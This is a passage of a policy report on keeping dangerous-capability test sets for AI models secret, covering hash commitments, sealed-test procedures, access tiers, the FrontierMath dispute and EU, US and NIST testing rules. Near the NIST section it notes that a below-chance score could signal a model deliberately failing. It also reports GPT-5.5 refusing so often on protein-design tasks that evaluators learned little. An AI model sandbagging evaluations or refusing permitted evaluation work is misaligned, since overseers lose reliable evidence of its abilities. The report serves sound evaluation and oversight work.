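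### Sealing a file with a hash

A custodian can seal a computer file with a cryptographic commitment, which *PROPYLA* (2017), a paper on secure storage, compares to a sealed envelope. The custodian runs the whole test set through a hash function, such as SHA-256, and publishes the resulting string immediately and the test set later. Anyone can then hash the published test set and compare the two strings, which will differ if the custodian has changed even a comma.

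A good commitment is *hiding*, meaning that the published string reveals nothing about the file, and *binding*, meaning that the custodian cannot find a different file that produces the same string.

A plain hash does not always hide its contents. If the custodian hashed each answer separately, a developer could still try all 31 possible answers to a five-option question. To prevent this, the custodian joins a long random value r to the message m before hashing:

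C = H(r | m)

H is the hash function, the vertical bar means "joined to", and C is the string that the custodian publishes. The custodian keeps r secret until it reveals m, so a developer would now have to guess r as well. If r is 16 bytes long, it has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values.

The random value is also useful for a file of 250 whole questions, even though nobody could guess the contents. Without it, a developer that bought a leaked copy could hash the copy and confirm that it was genuine.

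*Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (2026) uses this method for predictions about science. Some of its lists have a separate random value for each entry, so one entry can be revealed while the others stay secret. It also records the hashes in the Bitcoin blockchain, a public ledger that is very hard to alter, to prove that the lists existed by a certain date. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a test of AI forecasters, has them publish a hash of their predictions combined with a random value before they reveal the predictions.

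A dishonest custodian could still seal one easy test and one hard test, then reveal whichever gave the result it wanted. *Sealed bets* deals with this by leaving withdrawn lists on record and declaring each withdrawal. The custodian of a secret test could similarly number its commitments and account for every one.

A hash shows whether someone has changed the file, but not whether anyone has read it or whether the questions are any good. The custodian still needs careful reviewers and a safe place to keep the file.

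### The procedure, step by step

A sealed dangerous-capability test could work as follows. The depositary is an outside party that stores the encrypted file.

| Step | What happens | Who holds the seal |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Write | Specialists write the questions, and each sees only their own | The custodian, who can read everything |
| 2. Review | Other specialists check a share of the questions each, and the custodian tries them all on open-weight models | The custodian |
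| 3. Commit | The custodian fixes the questions, answers, marking rules and danger line, and publishes their hashes | The custodian |
| 4. Deposit | The custodian encrypts the file, divides the key among several people and deletes its own readable copy | The depositary has the file and the key holders have the key, so neither can read it alone |
| 5. Freeze | The developer publishes a hash of the model's weights, and the evaluator publishes a hash of the prompts, tools and token limit | The depositary and the key holders |
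| 6. Open | The key holders confirm that everything is frozen and release the key | The evaluator |
| 7. Score once | The evaluator runs the frozen model on its own computers or in an enclave, and reports one result | The evaluator |
| 8. Retire | The custodian publishes the harmless questions with their random values, or moves them to the development set | Nobody for published questions; the custodian for the rest |

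The developer must freeze the model before anyone opens the test. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) describes a certification procedure in which a company sees the audit data before committing to a model. Seeing the questions in a sealed test first would likewise let the developer tune the model to them. The evaluator must also check that the model it runs matches the published hash. It could not do this through the developer's ordinary interface.

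Dividing the key protects against corruption and accidents. In *Precision measurements of muonium and muonic helium hyperfine structure at J-PARC* (2025), a Japanese physics experiment deposits its encrypted secret with an outsider and bars the program's author and the password holder from doing the analysis. *Blinding for precision scattering experiments* recommends that opening not depend on one person's wishes or availability. A custodian could divide the key among five people so that any three could rebuild it. The custodian should also keep a second encrypted copy elsewhere, since losing the only one would waste months of work.

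Before the sealed test is opened, the evaluator and developer should agree to publish the score whatever it is, and decide which safeguards each possible score would require. Before the Muon g-2 team knew its result, it made a similar commitment to publish.

They also need to use the development set to find faults in the setup before they open the test. Hiding too much at this stage can make that harder. *Blind analysis in Physics experiments* (2023) reports that KTeV, a particle physics experiment, hid whether each correction raised or lowered its result, but had to reveal this early to assess its errors properly.

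### A result near the danger line

A single score can fall on the wrong side of the line because of sampling error. Suppose the line is 50% and a model could answer 54% of all such questions. On a sealed test of 250 questions, it would have about a 9% chance of scoring below the line. With a reusable test, the evaluator could at least compare the score with those of earlier versions of the model, but a sealed test provides only one score.

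The custodian can prepare for this by sealing two sets of 250 questions. If the score on the first set is between 44% and 56%, the evaluator opens the second and uses the combined score. This would reduce the chance of the 54% model ending up below the line to about 3%. The second set could be a reserve set if no model had seen it. The custodian has to publish the rule in advance, because otherwise someone who disliked the first score could demand another try.

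Moving the clearing limit below the danger line, as in the earlier example budget, would reduce the risk further. But it would also restrict more models that are safe, and their developers would need another sealed test to clear them.

### Faulty questions found after opening

People often find mistakes in a test by using it, as happened with FrontierMath. A sealed test goes straight from review to the run that matters, so people may discover an error in the answer key only when a model gives a different answer. The model's answer could be the correct one, just as LIGO's analysts could be right about a fake signal even if the sealed envelope describing it was wrong.

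A few faulty questions can change a decision. A model that gets 120 of 250 questions right scores 48%. If ten of the questions it supposedly got wrong had faulty answer keys, removing them would raise the score to 50%.

*Methods for a blind analysis of isobar data* (2019) says that after the STAR physics collaboration opens its data, it may correct only arithmetic errors and unintended departures from the approved procedure. It must also report the uncorrected result and explain the change. This rule is sensible, but mistakes in an answer key need a wider one, because they can occur even when the evaluator follows the procedure perfectly. Specialists who do not know how the model answered could decide which questions are faulty, and the evaluator could then publish the score with and without those questions.

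It would be a mistake to keep a wrong score just because the test was sealed. *Blind analysis in Physics experiments* quotes an earlier review's advice that there is no reason to publish a result known to be wrong just because the analysis was blind, but argues that one experiment did so.

### Appeals without a fresh test

A developer may complain that a high score came from a scoring error, or an outside expert that a low score came from a bad prompt. If either could demand a new run after seeing the result, people would appeal whenever they disliked a score, and the test would no longer be sealed in any useful sense.

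Some appeals can reuse the opened questions. The developer published a hash of the weights before the opening, so the evaluator can later prove that it still has the same model and that the model was fixed before it could have trained on those questions. If someone finds a better prompt six months later, the evaluator can develop it on other questions and then run the old model again on the opened set. The model should have no internet access, since the answers may now be online. The evaluator should report both scores, and decisions about safeguards should take the second into account if it is clearly higher.

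The opened questions can't reliably test a new version of the model, because its developer may have trained it on them. An appeal that depends on changes to the weights therefore requires another sealed set.

### The cost of a fresh set

A new set of 250 questions for each of 12 major releases a year would require 3,000 questions annually. At the rate virologists wrote questions for the VCT, that would take about 630 specialists, far more than most custodians could find and trust.

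Several developers could share an opening. If four of them froze their models by the same date, the evaluator could score all four on one set before releasing any results. The cautious error bound would rise only from 8.6 points for one model to 10.1 for four. With three openings a year, the custodian would need 750 questions and about 160 specialists. However, a developer that just missed a date would have to wait four months or release its model without a sealed result.

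It would be cheaper to use ordinary secret tests for most releases and save sealed ones for the most important decisions, such as whether to remove a safeguard. Two sealed sets a year would take about 106 specialists. But the custodian would have to define those decisions in advance, because otherwise a developer could ask for a sealed test only when it expected a low score.

Fresh questions also make it harder to decide what score should count as dangerous. A score of 50% on a hard set may indicate more ability than 60% on an easy one. The custodian can compare the sets by running open-weight models on both, but those models may be much weaker than the one under test and fail nearly all the hardest questions. Human experts could also take both sets, but each of them could then leak the questions.

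### Questions that have to stay secret

When a sealed test is opened, anyone should be able to check that the questions have not changed since it was sealed, but publishing some of them would help attackers. If the custodian has published only one hash for the test file, outsiders cannot check any question without seeing the entire file.

Separate commitments let the custodian publish the harmless questions with their random values and show the rest to a few trusted reviewers, who check them against the published hashes. The random values for the dangerous questions must stay secret as well. If they became public, an attacker who knew a question could test guesses at its answer against its hash, as is possible with Bricman's Hashmarks.

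The public would still have to trust the reviewers' judgment on whether the dangerous questions were fair. That is a serious limitation, because those questions may matter most to the decision. Moving them to the development set would also be risky, because many people would see them.

If the custodian destroys the dangerous questions, it should keep their hashes and a record of when it opened them, which models it tested on them and why it destroyed them. Otherwise, someone who later finds a copy may not be able to tell whether it was ever a real test.

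## Who should hold, run and see each part of a test set

A secret test is only as secure as the people who write, store and open it. The custodian has to decide who may see the questions, who may see the answers and who may see detailed results. It makes sense to give each party only what its job requires, and to consider what each might gain from a high or low score.

### The parties and their interests

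| Party | What it needs | What it could leak | What it might gain from a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question writers | Payment, and to know who will use their work | Their own questions and answers | Little, though bonuses for hard questions encourage obscure ones, which lower scores |
| Custodian | The whole test | The whole test | High scores draw attention and funding to the danger; developers who pay for the test may prefer low ones |
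| Developer's safety team | Early warning, and enough detail to trust it | Any questions it runs, and the results | A low score saves its employer work, but the team would take the blame for a missed danger |
| Developer's training team | To know when it must stop or change course | Whatever it learns can go into the next model | A low score avoids delays |
| Government institutes | Full results and transcripts | Material they pass to other agencies or contractors | A high score supports a request for more powers; a low one suits a government that wants to attract AI companies |
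| Independent evaluators | Access to the model, and usually the questions | What they learn at one developer while working for another | Repeat business may favour low scores, and publicity high ones |
| Academics | Enough questions to check that the test measures what it should | Questions they put in papers, code or online tools | A surprising result in either direction is easier to publish |
| The public | The method, an example, and a total with its margin of error | Anything published, which attackers can read too | Only an accurate score is useful |

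These are plausible motives rather than documented misconduct. The custodian is in the most delicate position because it holds everything and needs income. SecureBio says in its review of 2025 that it had a multi-year grant from the funder Coefficient Giving and several grants from the Frontier Model Forum, and had begun licensing its tests to developers as a more durable source of income. A custodian that depends on licences has a reason to avoid upsetting the companies that buy them.

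*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes several safeguards for auditors' independence that would also suit custodians. Auditors would have to disclose their financial ties, and standard terms would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. People moving between AI companies and audit firms would face a cooling-off period. The paper also calls for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine.

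### SecureBio's rules

SecureBio has published the most complete set of rules for separating these permissions. It withholds answers, question-level results and its held-out questions. It also runs its private tests itself for developers and forbids them to train on any part of a test.

Developers see SecureBio's report before publication and can point out confidential business information, which SecureBio removes from the public version. They cannot have a result removed because it makes them look bad. SecureBio also removes hazardous material, and says whether any of its cuts materially affect the conclusions. Where the results are suitable for publication, SecureBio releases its own report or statement alongside the company's, so that nobody has to rely on the company's summary.

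SecureBio asks some companies to cover its costs and takes no money from others. It discloses which companies pay and refuses funding that depends on the results. It can also change or decline a test if the protections against harmful use are too weak.

SecureBio's rules are less clear about what happens when a developer breaks them. SecureBio says its procedures would still protect against harmful misuse if a company violated its contract. But a company could make the score meaningless by training on the questions, even if this didn't help anyone build a weapon, and the rules set no penalty for that.

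The rules also do not hide the questions, which OpenAI's systems presumably received when SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 before its release.

### Sharing through the Frontier Model Forum

The VCT is much more widely available. The Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* lists it as a project completed under the forum's grant programme, and says the dataset is available to safety teams, regulators and academics who work on AI and biosecurity. Outsiders can therefore check the test, and developers can run it whenever they want. But nobody outside a developer can count how often that developer runs its own copy, so a query budget couldn't be enforced.

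Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows how much a developer can do with SecureBio's tests. The company ran them three times each on its open-weight model Beam and 12 other open models. On the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, a set of 200 questions on routine laboratory work, Beam scored 48.5%, against SecureBio's reference score of 33% for human experts. Reflection AI marked these answers by exact match, which requires the answer key. It also had three AI models mark the World Class Biology answers, so it presumably had the marking criteria for that test too.

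Because Reflection AI ran the tests itself, it could fix a fault that would have lowered scores. The software prompted models to write "ANSWER: $LETTERS", with the chosen options in place of "$LETTERS". Some models kept the dollar sign, so the scoring program treated their clear answers as missing. Reflection AI removed the sign before scoring. A custodian with time to read its own transcripts could have found the same fault.

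The drawback is that the same company ran and marked the test, then used the results to rate its own model's biological risk as "Limited". Because Beam's weights are public, SecureBio can at least run its held-out questions on its own computers and see whether the scores agree. It can't check a proprietary model this way unless the developer cooperates.

### FrontierMath and who owns the questions

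Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark tests mathematics, not dangerous capabilities, but the dispute over it shows what can go wrong when a developer owns a secret test. OpenAI commissioned 300 advanced problems for the benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI owns the problems and has the questions and solutions, apart from a held-out set. Epoch AI can test any company's model on the problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

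The mathematicians who wrote the FrontierMath problems signed non-disclosure agreements and could not email the problems or put them in online editors, according to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Many did not know an AI developer would receive their work.

Epoch AI announced the benchmark in November 2024 without mentioning OpenAI, because its contract required OpenAI's permission to do so. OpenAI gave permission shortly before announcing its o3 model on 20 December. According to *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle*, OpenAI reported that o3 had solved 25% of the problems, while earlier models had solved only 2%. A new version of the benchmark's paper acknowledged OpenAI's support the same day, but Epoch AI did not yet explain that OpenAI had access to the problems.

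The LessWrong post drew attention to the arrangement about a month later. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI replied that the contract had barred Epoch AI from revealing the funder or OpenAI's access, and that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder. OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on the problems. Epoch AI later added that the contract had allowed it to tell the problem writers that an AI company was paying, but it had told only some of them.

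Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had no access to a separate held-out set. But Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, wrote that the set was still under development and that Epoch AI could not vouch for o3's score until it had run its own test. Glazer personally believed the score was genuine. The set Epoch AI then described had 50 problems, and OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. Epoch AI later added the hardest problems and held some of them out, withholding both the questions and the solutions from OpenAI.

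There is no public evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems, but several commenters on the LessWrong post argued that it could benefit without doing so. If a company can run the test on demand, with no limit on queries, it can reuse the test adaptively, trying it on many small models to see which design changes help, instead of just learning from a single score how good each finished model is.

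The arrangement was also unfair to OpenAI's competitors. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* says that most other developers had only the 12 public sample problems. Epoch AI has since adopted a better rule for a separate collection of unsolved problems. On its *FrontierMath* page for that collection, Epoch AI offers, for a fee, the programs that check solutions, and promises to treat all organisations alike and give none exclusive access.

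A custodian of dangerous-capability tests should own the questions, even if developers help to pay for them. Otherwise a developer could stop a government institute or a rival evaluator from using the questions. The custodian should also let the question writers know who will see their work, and have the held-out set ready before anyone reports a score. One FrontierMath question writer doubted that even a written promise not to train on the questions would help much, because nobody could check it. Another commenter replied that it would at least increase the company's legal risk if a whistleblower revealed a breach.

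### Four tiers of access

The 600 questions in the earlier example budget could be divided into four tiers. The development set of 200 would become 50 open questions and 150 that the custodian shares, and the reserve would become the sealed tier.

| Tier | Who can see the questions | Conditions of entry | What the custodian logs | Penalty for a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open practice, 50 questions | Anyone | None | Nothing | None |
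| Shared, 150 questions | Named people in developers' safety teams, government institutes, evaluators and universities | A signed promise not to train on them, secure storage, and a unique marker in each copy | Who holds each copy, and the runs they report | Loss of the copy, and public notice of the breach |
| Run by the custodian, 250 questions | The custodian and any evaluator it appoints | A frozen model, and either an enclave or an enforceable ban on storing questions | Every model version, run and report | The score no longer counts, and the developer must treat the model as dangerous until a sealed test clears it |
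| Sealed, 150 questions | Nobody except the writers and reviewers until the test opens | A major decision of a kind defined in advance | Who held the keys, and when they used them | The same, with a new sealed set at the developer's expense |

A question can move to a more open tier but never back. Hazardous questions should stay out of the first two tiers altogether.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on biological safety tests proposes a similar division for information from evaluations. Some would go to the public, some would go only to trusted networks of experts, and some would not be shared.

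If a developer cheats, it is better to assume that its model is dangerous than to ban the developer from testing. That assumption removes the benefit of a falsely low score. When ImageNet excluded Baidu's team for a year, the ban mostly hurt the team. But if a custodian refused to test a leading AI model, everyone else would lose their independent evidence about what the model could do. The custodian cannot order a company to add safeguards, so developers would have to agree before their first test that cheating means their model will be treated as dangerous.

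The custodian could also roughly check for tuning by comparing scores on the shared and secret questions, though only a large gap would be good evidence of it.

An independent organisation could hold most of the test questions. A government institute may be better placed to hold the hazardous ones, since it can more easily use security-cleared staff and facilities. Academics could do much of their work with open and retired questions, and read secret ones at the custodian's offices when they need to check the test itself.

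### Whether developers should run secret questions during training

The best argument for giving a developer's safety team the secret questions is that dangerous abilities can appear before training ends, and outsiders often arrive too late to help. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. A safety team inside the company could test every snapshot of the model during training, and would know how to get the best performance from it. The Frontier Model Forum says outside assessments can complement a developer's internal safety work but not replace it. It also suggests using internal assessors who are sufficiently independent of the team that runs the main tests.

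The FrontierMath critics' objection also applies here, since the scores could guide training. A developer could try to prevent this by having its safety team keep the questions, answers and scores, and giving its training team no access to the files.

But an early warning is useful only if someone acts on it, so the safety team has to share some information outside the team. Suppose the team tests 20 snapshots on 250 secret questions. The table applies the earlier worst-case formulas to this example, with a 5% risk of a larger error.

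| What the training team learns | Error bound |
|---|---|
| The exact total for every snapshot | 48 points |
| Whether each snapshot is above or below the danger line | 19 points |
| Nothing until the first alarm, after which the team stops using the questions | 12 points |

For comparison, the bound for a single result is 8.6 points. Reporting nothing until the first alarm therefore preserves most of the test's value, as long as the wall holds.

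A wall between the safety and training teams may not hold for long. Employees change teams, and both teams answer to the same executives, who want to meet a release date. If the company suddenly orders its engineers to remove virology papers from the training data, they can guess what the tests found. A cooling-off period for staff who move from safety to training would help. Outsiders would also need some way to check that the teams remain separate. The audits that Brundage and colleagues propose include interviews with staff and access to governance records, which might show whether scores had reached the training team.

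This risk is largely unnecessary for tests with many separate questions. The safety team can run the shared questions on every snapshot and call in the custodian when the score approaches the danger line. Because the developer might have tuned its model to the shared questions, the custodian should also run the secret ones at least once during training and report only whether the model has crossed the line.

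A wall makes more sense for long cyber tasks, because there may be too few of them to split into shared and secret sets. A company that learns only after training that its model can break into a corporate network may already have been running it internally for weeks.

### Access to the test and access to the model

In AI evaluation, "access" usually refers to what an evaluator can do with the model, not to who can see the test. Charnock and colleagues divide this kind of access into three parts: access to the model itself, information about how the developer built and tested it, and the time available. They then define three access levels.

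| Level | What the evaluator can do with the model | Information from the developer | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Send questions and read the outputs, sometimes including the model's reasoning or a version without safety training | Minimal | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2, "grey-box" | Also see the probabilities of possible outputs and some internal signals, and fine-tune the model on the evaluator's data | Substantial | Models with significantly greater abilities |
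| AL3, "white-box" | Also inspect and change the model's internal workings, and choose how fine-tuning adjusts it | Comprehensive | Very large jumps in ability, or release decisions that depend on the result |

Giving testers more access to a model can reduce the chance that they miss a dangerous ability. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.5, OpenAI had switched off its external filters for biological content, but the model itself was still trained to refuse. It refused so often on ABLE, a set of nine protein-design tasks, that SecureBio could draw few conclusions. SecureBio might have learned more from a version without safety training, but not from keeping the questions more secret.

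Deeper access to the model can also make a secret test more efficient. If the evaluator can see the probability the model gives each answer, it may need fewer repeat runs to get a stable score, though this wouldn't reduce the sampling error.

However, deeper access does not keep the questions secret. An evaluator can have AL3 access through an interface on the developer's servers, which protects the weights but lets the developer record every question. Fine-tuning is especially risky, because uploading secret questions as training data gives the developer a ready-to-use file. The evaluator should fine-tune only on open or shared questions. An enclave, by contrast, can hide the questions well but limit the evaluator to AL1.

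Developers worry about leaks too. Charnock and colleagues warn that output probabilities can reveal details of a model's design, and that evaluators who work for several companies may carry knowledge from one to another. They recommend giving evaluators only the information they need, through accounts that expire automatically, and recording what each person opens. A custodian could reasonably require the same safeguards before sharing any questions with a developer's staff.

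## What laws, government programmes and evaluators' standards require

Official rules cover an evaluator's access to a model in much more detail than anyone's access to a secret test. The strongest protection for test questions is in the EU's code of practice, which bars developers from storing or analysing what outside evaluators send. But the code sets no query limit, and neither do the published rules of NIST's new blind-data programme or the guidance from the international network of government AI institutes. The US government has not published its separate framework for testing models' hacking abilities, so outsiders can't tell whether it contains a limit.

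### The EU rule against storing test questions

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) gives them a voluntary way to show that they comply. Its safety chapter covers risks including biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused.

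A company that signs must normally test a new model itself and also have qualified outside evaluators test it. Under Appendix 3.5, it may not store or analyse the inputs or outputs of the evaluators' test runs without their express permission. This is stricter than zero data retention, which would still let a developer learn from questions it doesn't keep. A program that sorted each question by topic as it arrived would break the rule even if it deleted the text immediately. The filters that developers use to block dangerous requests also analyse inputs, so on a strict reading the evaluators have to permit them or the developer has to switch them off.

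The rule applies only to outside evaluations, so it does not restrict a developer that runs its own copy of the VCT. It also doesn't cover the reported score, which the developer can still use to guide its next version. An evaluator who needs the developer's goodwill for future tests may feel obliged to give permission.

Running the test in an enclave would let the evaluator check that the developer was complying, but the Code does not require this. The Code does call for the same kind of hardware, where appropriate, to protect the weights of unreleased models while they are running. A developer who already uses such hardware to protect weights would have less reason to refuse an evaluator who wanted to use it to protect a test.

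### Time, test sets and past results

Appendix 3.4 lists what a developer must give the teams that test its models. The teams should get access to the version with the fewest safeguards, if appropriate, and enough computing power for long and repeated runs. They also need engineering help to find bugs and refusals that lower scores. A query budget is compatible with these requirements because it limits reported results, not runs.

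The Code gives 20 business days, or about four weeks, as an example of enough time for most tests. UK AISI and Apollo Research had less than one week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Developers must also share test sets and past results with these teams, as appropriate. A custodian could use them to check whether a developer's practice questions overlap with the secret ones, and how many versions the developer has already tried. But a developer that passes on questions it holds under licence exposes them again, so the custodian's licence should specify who else may receive them. The Code does not give developers a matching right to see an outside evaluator's questions.

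The Code's glossary lists keeping test data out of training as one way to show that an evaluation is valid, for example by separating training and test sets and respecting canary strings. It gives these as examples and does not ban training on test data. The same list includes large samples, repeated runs and careful inspection of outputs, but not limits on testing successive versions with the same questions.

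Developers must also run lighter tests throughout a model's development, at points they choose in advance. These tests don't have to meet the standards in Appendix 3, so the shared questions in the four-tier scheme would be enough.

### An exemption that rewards low scores

A developer can skip outside evaluation if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. The developer must also foresee no materially different way the new model could cause harm, and know of no difference between the models that would materially raise the risk.

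A falsely low score could therefore help a developer avoid the outside test that might have exposed it. The Code calls for a safety margin wide enough to allow for measurement error but gives no figure. On a test the size of the VCT, the gap between two scores near 50% has a standard error of about 4 points if the models' errors are independent. A new model that was really 5 points better would score no higher than the old one about 10% of the time, even without tampering.

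### How the EU can enforce its rules

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models for breaking the AI Act. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

The fines are for breaking the Act, not the Code. A developer that follows the Code could still be found to have broken the Act, and one that departs from the Code does not automatically commit an offence. A developer who secretly logged an evaluator's questions would weaken its claim to have tested the model properly, but the Code sets no penalty for the logging itself.

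A breach would also be difficult to detect. The Commission's AI Office can ask a signatory for a detailed description of its evaluations and their results, which the signatory must keep for at least ten years after releasing the model. These records could help the office work out how often the signatory had used a test, although the Code does not require a count of runs. They would be less likely to show that someone had copied the questions from a server, but a whistleblower could probably reveal this.

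Article 92 of the Act also lets the Commission evaluate a model itself if a developer's information is insufficient, or to investigate serious risks. The Commission can request access through the developer's interface or by other technical means, so in principle the EU could run its own secret tests without waiting for a developer to volunteer.

### The unpublished US framework

In the United States, the main arrangements are voluntary. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the government signed new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May. On 2 June, an executive order called for a framework to test whether advanced models could carry out cyberattacks. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House finished the framework by its August deadline.

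Axios's *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cites three people familiar with the discussions who said the White House planned to share the framework's details only with participating companies. The standards for the tests are classified, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Next Web reports that only the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence agency, can see the benchmarks.

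Fortune (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a risk to national security, but a person familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Developers can give the government a model for up to 30 days before release.

Classifying the test tasks makes sense because an intelligence agency can build them around undisclosed software flaws, and an attacker could use those tasks too. But publishing the number of tasks, the token limit, the danger threshold and the number of retests allowed would not help anyone solve them.

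Because the framework is secret, outsiders can't tell whether a reassuring result came from the first attempt or the tenth. They also can't tell whether the agencies run models on government computers or send classified questions through the developers' interfaces.

The reported focus on closed models leaves out open-weight ones, which would be the easiest to test in secret. According to Fortune, smaller and open-source developers worry that customers will come to prefer closed models that appear to have government approval.

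The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Organisations from the left and right had written a letter asking for its release, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

The public may also see fewer results. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that officials told the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out the executive order. The pause keeps information from developers who read the reports, but it also makes the public rely more on developers' own accounts.

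### NIST's tests on blind data

NIST has taken a more open approach in its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which it launched in July 2026. The programme tests models on data that their developers can't see. NIST (2026) invites organisations to submit a model or to contribute an unpublished dataset and a task. Contributors learn how leading models do on their data without publishing it. According to its *FAQs*, NIST protects both the data and the models as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive but unclassified material.

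None of the first three tests measures a dangerous capability. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists 641 trials on reading measurements from quantum dots (tiny semiconductor devices), 10,000 on checking human genetic variants, and 3,000 on spotting public safety emergencies in images. But the basic arrangement would suit a virology test, as long as NIST kept the hazardous questions out of its public reports.

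Anyone who accepts the participation agreement and the evaluation plan can submit a model that works with the programme's interface. NIST tests models in the order they arrive, as capacity allows, and will accept only a very limited number in the first phase. Its road map and FAQs set no limit on how often a developer can submit, whereas developers usually have to wait four months between submissions to NIST's face-recognition tests.

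A queue is a poor substitute for a limit because it slows developers down only when the programme is busy. A limit would matter most on the smallest test. If NIST scored answers as right or wrong, the error bound for 100 models fixed in advance would be 8 percentage points on a test of 641 questions and 2 points on a test of 10,000.

NIST publishes exact scores and names the organisations that submit models. That should discourage repeated submissions like those that got Baidu's team into trouble, but it also gives every developer detailed feedback.

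The first published results cover one example model. NIST's *AITE Test Results* reports that the model's average error rate on the genetics test was 56.1%, with a 95% range of 54.9% to 57.2%. Random guessing would give about 50%, so the model did reliably worse than chance. On a dangerous-capability test, a result like this would suggest a faulty setup or deliberate failure.

Another NIST programme, GenAI, relies more on participants' honesty. Participants may not examine the test data by hand, train on it or pass on material that NIST supplies, and they must stop using the material when the challenge ends. These rules are sensible for ordinary research, but a custodian of dangerous questions would want to keep the files on its own computers.

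### Washington's request to test first

UK AISI's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* describes a 2024 agreement in which the two government institutes planned to test models jointly, share access to them and exchange staff.

That cooperation came under strain in September 2026. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to UK AISI, although comparable US organisations had access, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The newspaper said it was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch. Anthropic did not publicly explain why. Semafor reports fears in Britain that the US government would become the only one reviewing the most advanced models.

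Later that month, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let US agencies test their new models before UK AISI did. Citing Politico, Kelly (2026) says in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. The request followed the release of models including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol on 22 September.

The administration wanted to make sure US systems were secure before sharing the models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). In *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, Stan (2026) quotes an official who gave a blunter reason: "Because they're American companies". The official also told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. If so, the policy had apparently not stopped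 UK AISI from testing major models before release until Mythos 5.1.

The order of testing matters because there is little time before a release. If a developer handed over a model 30 days early and US agencies used all 30, UK AISI would have no time left. Splitting the period equally would give each side about 11 business days, roughly half of what the EU Code considers enough for most tests. Testing at the same time would be better, and would also stop the developer from changing the model between the two tests.

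The US government had reversed its request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report carried in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). American developers could again give UK AISI their models before release.

On 1 December, UK AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. Both models compromised the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, although a setup error gave them extra starting access. The institute tested them with their safeguards off, which suggests that OpenAI cooperated. The publication date alone does not show whether it tested them before release.

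### Sharing scores instead of questions

Governments could save a lot of expert time by pooling their secret tests. The international network has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. If each member wrote its own 250 virology questions at the VCT's ratio of questions to specialists, they would need about 530 specialists in total, whereas one shared set would need about 53.

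But a leak from any member would spoil a shared test for all of them. Some questions would also be valuable to the government that received them. A cyber task based on an undisclosed flaw, for example, could help an intelligence agency break into foreign computers. The dispute in September gave governments another reason to withhold questions, since a country that shares its best ones could later lose access to the models it wants to test.

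Governments can get much of the benefit of sharing secret questions by sharing only their scores. Suppose the US and UK institutes each test the same frozen model on 250 secret questions of their own. If the model scores about 50%, each result has a 95% margin of error of 6.2 percentage points. The average of the two results has a margin of 4.4 points, the same as a single test with all 500 questions, even though neither government has seen the other's questions.

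Separate tests also help detect cheating. If the two sets were equally hard, which the institutes could check with open-weight models, a gap of 9 points or more between the scores would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. A gap that large would therefore be a reason to suspect that the developer had obtained one of the sets.

For this to work, both governments need access to the same version of the model, and they should share scores with each other before either reports to the developer. Rivalry over who tests first is therefore a bigger obstacle than reluctance to share questions. If only US agencies can test a model in time, other governments will have to decide whether to trust results from classified tests they cannot inspect.

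### Guidance for evaluators

The network's July 2026 guidance, International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, is for outside evaluators who run existing automated tests. It says that keeping the questions, the answers or both private can reduce contamination. It also recommends dividing a test into three separate sets:

- two to five questions for first experiments
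- 70% to 80% of the questions for tuning prompts and settings
- 20% to 30% for the final reported run, which evaluators should not look at during tuning.

The restriction on the final set is the closest the guidance comes to a query limit, but it applies to each evaluation separately. An evaluator could follow it and still test dozens of successive models on the same final questions.

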